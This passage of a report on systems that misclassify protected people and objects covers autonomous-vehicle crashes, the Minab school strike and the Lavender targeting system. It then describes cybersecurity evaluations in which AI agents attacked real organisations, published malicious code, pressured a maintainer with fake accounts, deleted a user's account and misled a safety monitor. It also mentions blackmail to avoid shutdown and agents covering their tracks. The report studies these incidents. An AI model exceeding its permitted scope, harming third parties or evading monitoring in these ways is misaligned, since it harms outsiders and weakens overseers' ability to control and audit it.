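At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have classed the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That would have left more than enough room to stop. But Uber ran this test itself, on the one case its engineers knew they had to fix, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other cases, such as a man pushing a shopping trolley.

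### San Francisco, October 2023

Five years after the Tempe crash, in which the car never classified the woman correctly, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured another pedestrian. It classified her correctly most of the time, but then lost track of her and misclassified the collision itself. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline compiled from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

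On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic forced her to stop partway, in front of a Nissan and in the lane next to a robotaxi. The robotaxi had been tracking her for more than 30 seconds. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether two other road users might collide with each other. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi's lane.

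The robotaxi stopped tracking the pedestrian continuously two seconds before it hit her, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked anyway, because it detected something in the road ahead and treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user. This is a safer default than Uber's treatment of "other" objects. But the car braked too late to help much, and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

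Cruise stated that its car "unavoidably" struck her. Koopman, citing Exponent, points out that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. She was then about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) away. Stopping in that distance from 18.4 mph takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², which is hard braking but less than the limit Uber had set for its system.

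The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. According to Cruise's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a part of the software called the Collision Detection Subsystem then determined the car's next action, based on who or what was involved, how severe the collision seemed and where the impact was, such as the front or the side. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

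This collision was frontal, but the subsystem classed it as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over and dragged the woman some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The system detected her legs briefly, but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body's resistance to the car's movement made a wheel slip, and the car stopped when it detected the slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

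The rule to pull over after a minor side impact is probably sensible, since it clears the road, but it caused harm here because the software applied it to the wrong kind of event. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the robotaxi was working as designed when it dragged a woman along the street. A pedestrian-recognition test would probably have missed this fault, because the robotaxi had recognised her while she was on her feet.

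In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the update would keep the cars stationary in similar cases. Koopman argues for a broader precaution. The car had recent evidence that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, so he thinks it should not have moved again without permission from Cruise's remote staff. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

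Cruise paid for both reports that Koopman used, and the public version of Exponent's has redactions. But the reports contain much that reflects badly on the company, including the missed chance to brake, which makes them more credible on those points.

### Goseong, November 2023

A month after the San Francisco collision, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a technician and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He had come to check whether the robot was working properly. The robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was lifting, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), which relied on an early report from the Yonhap news agency. If that is true, his death is a clear example of a machine misclassifying a person.

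The police gave a different account the next day. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station described the robot as a simple machine, without artificial intelligence, that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. Another police official, speaking anonymously, denied that the robot had confused a man with a box. Security footage indicated that the technician had approached the robot holding a box, and the official thought this had probably triggered the robot.

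According to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police thought human error was more likely to be the cause than a problem with the machine, but they were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed. A search found no later official finding on the death.

If the anonymous official was right, the sensor made no mistake, because there was a box in front of it. The robot had classes for the things it handled but none for people, so it could not have misclassified the technician. His safety depended on some other means of stopping the robot or keeping him out of its reach. The case resembles the empty protected class described earlier and is not evidence that a definition of "person" failed.

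### From one crash to a rate

Investigators of the Tempe crash could establish the order of events in detail because the car had recorded every class it gave the woman. Simulations then helped show which of those events mattered. Volvo's simulation is easier to interpret because its main difference from the real crash was that Volvo's emergency braking was on. Uber's simulation tested several software changes at once, so it cannot show which one would have saved her.

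These investigations don't establish how often such software misclassifies people. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and passing pedestrians damaged a stationary test car in two. In the remaining two, the test car hit a bollard or a parked car. No test car hit a pedestrian in these incidents, but the software may still have failed to recognise some.

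Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the software classed a jaywalker as a bicycle on one of those trips and she crossed safely, the car's data would have recorded a bicycle, and there would have been no accident to investigate. The NTSB learned that the "bicycle" of 18 March was a woman on foot only because the car hit her.

Investigators also depend on what companies tell them. NHTSA cited two crash reports and two public reports in its investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The software that Cruise recalled was running on 950 cars. The morning after the October collision, Cruise's managers briefed officials without mentioning that the car had dragged the woman. According to Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the managers played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but connection problems probably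 kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly.

To estimate how often the software fails to recognise a person, someone would have to go through video of ordinary trips and mark every person who crossed the road, without relying on the software's own list. They would then count how many of those people the software had put in another class.

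## Targeting records that listed protected people and buildings as military

A military targeting system helps people choose what to hit, unlike the cars in Tempe and San Francisco, which were supposed to avoid hitting anything. Classifying a protected building as military can therefore make it a target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. US records still listed the site as a military facility.

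### A classification with legal force

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and on civilian objects such as homes and schools. An officer who puts a building on a target list is therefore making a legal judgement that it is a military objective. The rule protects a class of people and buildings, and the target list is part of how that class is defined.

The law of war regulates how an attacker classifies a target, whereas Asimov's First Law includes no rule for how a robot finds out who is human. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes this duty as customary law that binds the country anyway. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* explains that "feasible"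 means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and technical means available. A commander who receives information from others must still assess how reliable it is.

The protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt. Just Security, another legal website, argues that a working school in session is clearly civilian. But the presumption helps only if somebody has doubts, and a planner who reads "naval facility" in an official database may not doubt that the site is military.

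A wrong label can also defeat the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian casualties are excessive relative to the expected military advantage. As Just Security points out, an officer who believed the school was an unoccupied military facility might have expected minimal risk to civilians. The attack would then have appeared proportionate, because the officer's estimate of casualties would have left out the children.

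### From the record to the strike

The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

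The public account of how the old label survived comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* attributes the same account to Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm Bloomberg's reporting.

The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

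The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. If both reports are right, anyone who checked even these old images against the label might have seen a school.

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The Minab site went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps commanders with tasks from choosing targets to directing operations. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. According to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026),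 Centcom officers then created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Later checks could have caught the error. A target normally goes through several reviews, which may involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. An optional step called target vetting checks the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it. Civilian-harm specialists had also come to review targets routinely, though the rules did not require it. But Centcom's team of them had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. A no-strike list, which registers protected sites, could in principle have contradicted the database entry.

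The label probably became harder to question as it moved through this process. It began as an analyst's judgement about a naval base, then became one of many inputs to Maven, then part of a recommendation, and finally a set of coordinates. If the label is wrong, even an accurate missile following those coordinates will hit the wrong building. Someone who sees a recommended target may not know how old the judgement behind it is. It is not public how much of the entry's history each reviewer saw.

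The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the preliminary findings that a precision strike directly targeted the school, rather than destroying it as a side effect of an attack on the neighbouring base.

### The UN's account and the unpublished inquiry

A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September 2026. It found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This could be consistent with an outdated label, because planners may have believed that the commander was in a building they already considered military. But if the supposed commander was the main reason for the strike, correcting the label might not have prevented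 it.

The mission described the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation of the laws of war is a war crime if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly, and the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike was one. According to Zee News, a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

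The Pentagon has not published its conclusions, which could help settle how much the planners knew. In March it announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. By September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the report's release.

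On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, still said the causes of the strike had not been disclosed. That month, Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) also relied on the New York Times' March report to explain what had gone wrong.

### How many people died

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 180. The prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count, a final toll of 156, in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

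Earlier figures were higher. Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. Later that month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168 deaths in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). In September, the UN mission cited Iranian officials' figure of more than 150 dead, including about 120 schoolchildren. The Los Angeles Times also reports more than 150 dead, but counts at least 123 children among them.

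Most of these numbers therefore come from Iranian officials. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said nobody outside the government had confirmed the toll, which officials then put at 168 to 180. Human Rights Watch later matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. That supports the account of many deaths but does not establish an exact total.

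### AI's part in the Minab strike

According to preliminary findings reported in March, outdated data was to blame. Officials who later described the fuller inquiry also cited over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing factors.

The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. People had classified the building as military years earlier, and none of these accounts establishes that an AI system made that classification.

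The main reason to think that AI has received too much of the blame is that the analyst's note went astray in 2019 and repeated reviews failed to correct the entry. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, also held people responsible. He told the newspaper that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades.

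The opposing argument is that fast processing leaves less time to notice a wrong label. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The inquiry's officials also said that some Centcom staff wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. If they checked less carefully as a result, the software contributed to the error even if it worked as Palantir intended. Amnesty International UK argues that using AI increases the risk of failures like this one.

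A simple formula helps to separate these arguments. If N is the number of targets, e the share with a wrong label and c the chance that a review catches a wrong one, the expected number of wrongful strikes is

N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a force selects 100 targets, 0.5 per cent of them are wrongly labelled as military, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.05. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 and hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors, the expected number rises fifty-fold to 2.5, even though the labels are as accurate as before.

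Palantir's defence concerns e, while the argument about speed concerns N and c, so both can be right. For this one building, the question is whether a slower review would have caught the error. Earlier reviews had failed to correct it, which suggests that more time alone might not have been enough. But reviewers might have asked harder questions just before an attack than in a routine review, and with more time, staff might have looked for the analyst's note.

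Software could also help catch errors. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting specialists have suggested automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. A mismatch would give a planner the doubt needed to trigger the legal presumption of civilian use.

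Based on the public evidence, AI did not create the wrong label, but it probably made it less likely that someone would correct it in time. How much less likely is unknown. Even without Maven, the order for a huge opening assault would have put pressure on reviewers, though planners might not have been able to prepare so many targets.

### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine reported a different kind of error, involving a machine-learning system called Lavender. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

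Lavender learned from data about people already labelled as operatives, such as their patterns of communication, and then looked for similar patterns in the rest of the population. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained it said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. These workers do jobs such as fighting fires and rescuing people from collapsed buildings, and the law of war specifically protects them. In Gaza they worked for the Hamas-run government, which may be why the team counted them as operatives.

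This widened the class of operatives, and everyone wrongly added to it lost the protection owed to civilians. It could also affect many people outside the training data. If a model learns that a rescue worker's phone use is typical of an operative, it may also give a high score to an ambulance driver who calls the same people at the same hours.

Lavender's definition of an operative also depended on a threshold, as an object detector's definition of a person does. One officer told Abraham that the number of people marked changed with the threshold the army set. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

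### The reported error rate

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. The figure came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had marked, after which the army approved wide use of its lists. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would have about 3,700 wrong entries. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

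With a sample of 300, for instance, random variation alone would leave a range of roughly 7 to 13 per cent. A bigger problem is what the check counted as correct. Abraham reported that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate at identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, but someone can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 people marked were affiliated with it, and that 150 of those were civil defence workers, police officers or clerks. The check would still give 90 per cent, although only 750 of the 1,000 were fighters. (The figure of 150 is invented.)

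The officers said human review did little to correct this. They described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. This check might reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male firefighter.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about what Lavender was and partly about how much checking followed. Even a database entry can mislead an analyst, as the Minab case suggests, but a thorough independent examination would be much more likely than a 20-second look to reveal that a civilian had been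 wrongly marked.

The Guardian published a similar account at the same time, but it drew on the same six interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. No outside test of Lavender's error rate appears to be public. The claim about civil defence workers in the training data is weaker still, because it comes from one anonymous source. The Minab case has firmer support. Satellite images show how the site changed, and weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the school as parts of a US Tomahawk, a weapon Iran does not have.

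### An outdated label and a loose one

The Minab entry was presumably correct when someone made it and became wrong when the building became a school. If the source is right about the training data, some of Lavender's labels were wrong from the start.

The two faults need different corrections. For Minab, the military needed to connect its databases, record when someone last verified each entry, and block strikes based on old entries until someone had checked those entries against current images. Correcting one entry would have changed only that building's status.

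To fix Lavender's definition, the team would have had to decide who counted as a fighter under the law, relabel the training data, retrain the model and then review everyone it had already marked. Newer data would not have been enough, because labelling a rescue worker as an operative would still train the model to mark rescue workers as operatives, however recent the record of his phone calls. Comparing the model's output with the training labels would not have exposed the fault either, because a model that marked him as an operative would match those labels.

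## AI agents that took real organisations for test targets

The planners of the Minab strike had a record of what each building was, although the record was wrong. An AI agent that attacks computers in a security test may have no such record, and then has to work out which systems it is allowed to attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common form of this test, developers ask a model to retrieve a piece of secret information (the "flag") from a machine on a simulated network. The model should attack only that network, so everyone else's computers are the protected class.

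The rule is roughly "do not attack x if x is real and x is not part of the exercise". An outsider's computer can therefore lose its protection if the model decides that the computer is simulated, or accepts that it is real but assumes that its owner has agreed to take part. In 2026, Claude models made each of these mistakes during tests and broke into real organisations' systems.

### Three organisations in six runs

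Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environments it used. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

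The false statement that the model had no internet access in effect defined anything it could reach as part of the exercise, including a real company's website. A site that looked real would not disprove this, because test designers often include realistic details. Anthropic later advised testers, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the factual claim becomes false and misleads the model. Permissions enforced outside the model would not depend on either sentence.

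Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gained internet access and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The rate at which Claude mistakes outsiders for test targets cannot be calculated from these figures, because a model can make that mistake only when it comes across an outsider's system, and Anthropic does not say in how many runs Claude did so.

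The most important difference between the models was in what they did once evidence appeared that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | How it classified the target after that evidence | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | As real in all four runs; in two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's systems |
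| Internal research model | 1 | As simulated for most of the run, then as real | Stopped the attack |

Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag on its assigned target when it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but did not treat it as an outsider.

At one point, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself again that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouch for secure connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

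Only the research model reclassified its target as real and acted on the change. It stopped after finding that a machine it had broken into belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, after breaking out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Claude, by contrast, used a connection that was already open. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 700 agents acted as a coordinated swarm in the Hugging Face attack and often tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The article does not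 say that the agents were mistaken about whether Hugging Face was real.

### The revised account

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then broke into a third party's machine. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as connected with the exercise.

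Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish the task.

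To look for bias, researchers showed each result Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1 per cent during the incident. For the research model, while it was debating whether the internet was real, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since the copies lacked the earlier context, which included the claim that there was no internet access.

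A model can keep a wrong classification by misreading the evidence against it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model is told it is in a simulation and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that this is true. It then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds should fall to about even (1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰). But if the model treats each sign as equally likely in both places, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however many signs it sees.

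Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments, and suspects that this may lead them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model reasoned that reckless or dishonest behaviour was acceptable because a website or application was simulated. The model was right about the simulation, but Anthropic objects to its inference that it could therefore do harm, because a model that reasons this way is safe only while it can tell simulations from real settings.

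### Correlation and intervention

Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the model could get the flag only by going outside the stated limits. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively. In every harmful run, the model described something about the situation as fake in its reasoning. Mythos 5 usually described the whole environment as simulated, but in 24 per cent of its harmful runs it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

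This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. A model might do harm because it believes its targets are fake, or it might adopt whatever belief lets it finish the task. The model was also correct that these exercises were simulated, which makes its conduct harder to interpret. Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* work, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, also used experimental scenarios.

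To help separate these explanations, researchers replayed the real transcripts from chosen points, edited what the model saw or had just thought, and measured what it did next.

| Model and measure | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model: backs away from the target within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| Research model: same measure | Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
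| Research model: same measure | Reasoning starts with a statement that the target is real | 100% |
| Research model: same measure | Reasoning starts with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Mythos 5: acts outside its permitted environment | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5: same measure | Technical signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7: acts against the real company | None | 69% |
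| Opus 4.7: same measure | Record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7: same measure | Notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7: same measure | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The research model never backed away when the target seemed fictitious, and always did when its reasoning began by stating that the target was real. Some of this difference may come from interrupting the model, because even a neutral opening sentence made it back away more often (14 per cent of the time, up from 5.5).

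The 5.5 per cent figure also suggests that the original stop was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 further actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic notes that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model could continue indefinitely.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but hardly changed its rate of harmful action. A more direct message, stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

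Mythos 5 called its targets "simulated", and the possibility that they were real did not stop it from attacking them. In practice, its rule seems to have been closer to "do not attack what is certainly real". Such a rule would fail to protect most of the systems an agent encounters, since the agent can rarely be certain that a system is real.

For Opus 4.7, the relevant question was whether it had permission. It already treated the company as real, so further evidence of this made no difference. When questioned afterwards, it described the company as real in 89 per cent of answers and itself as authorised to access the system in 75 per cent. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

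These replays have a weakness, because each starts with a transcript full of the model's earlier actions, and models tend to continue what they are already doing. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

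Its answers also changed during the run. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Text in a conversation can reorganise a model's representations, as the word-grid experiment found, but Anthropic's questions cannot show whether that happened here.

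Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak evidence that it doubted the environment was simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences to examine 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. In 44 of them, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic does not treat this result as decisive.

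### An exercise with the internet switched on

In a separate incident between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access while testing them on two security exercises, and no false claim about that access was involved. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

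In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model had wrongly assumed the project belonged to the system it was supposed to attack. The model reasoned that the project's maintainers, whose cooperation the attack needed, were part of the simulation, yet it described other users in the same conversation as real people.

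Anthropic replayed this transcript too. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Infobae reports that the rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5 per cent.

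In AISI's own simulated versions of the exercise, however, stating plainly that the target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the frequency of attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

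The two sets of results may be compatible. Anthropic's successful warning came before the attack and was in the model's own notes, which the model may trust more than a statement from someone else. AISI also started with a new simulation instead of the original transcript. But the AISI finding suggests that wrong classification was not the whole problem, since the model could give the correct answer about the victim and attack anyway, which is closer to knowingly breaking a protective rule.

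The reason newer models do better is also unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it would treat an outsider when it suspects nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions in its reasoning that it is in one.

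### Live data treated as part of a test

Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account from the real company's system in one of its four runs. It had counted 433 users there and called them real, but it thought the organisers of the exercise might have added one of them as the flag.

Opus 4.7 had therefore identified the data as live, but mistakenly treated it as material for the exercise, so a "production data" label alone might not have prevented the account's deletion. The notice in the replay experiment worked better because it addressed permission, although the model still read public pages or user data in about a fifth of replays. After questioning, the model listed the deletion among the things it should not have done.

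### What the companies reported

Nearly all the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them, and developers' incident reports are selective. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in July, neither had noticed the intrusion. The July report described access to several hundred rows of live data in the Opus 4.7 incident but omitted the deleted account, which the September assessment included. Anthropic published a redacted version of the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

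A developer can also miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's first search left out the set of transcripts that contained the January incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity, but that finding depends on Claude's ability to recognise mistakes that other Claude models had made.

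OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to CNA. The company said AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, as recounted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. The report on Anthropic that METR published in November is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

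A wrong classification can keep an incident from being reported. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

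## Methods for keeping a definition stable, and how they have been tested

To find a faulty definition, a checker needs to compare it with something other than the system's own statements, such as other entries in the same database, an earlier version of the model, or a list of cases that people have already judged. Anthropic's monitor relied on the system's own statements. Existing methods differ mainly in what they compare the definition with, and that largely determines which faults they miss.

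### Contradictions in a written ontology

A written ontology states its classes, their members and the relations among them in a form that a program can reason about. Suppose a building site's ontology contains four lines:

1. Nothing is both a human and an object.
2. Every piece of equipment is an object.
3. Worker 17 is a human.
4. Worker 17 is a piece of equipment.

Lines 2 and 4 imply that worker 17 is an object. Line 3 classifies her as a human, and line 1 rules out being both, so a program can detect the contradiction without any other information about the site. Without line 1, the other lines are consistent and the program misses the bad entry. But the program cannot determine which line is wrong. An engineer has to find out, and one in a hurry could delete line 3 just to remove the contradiction.

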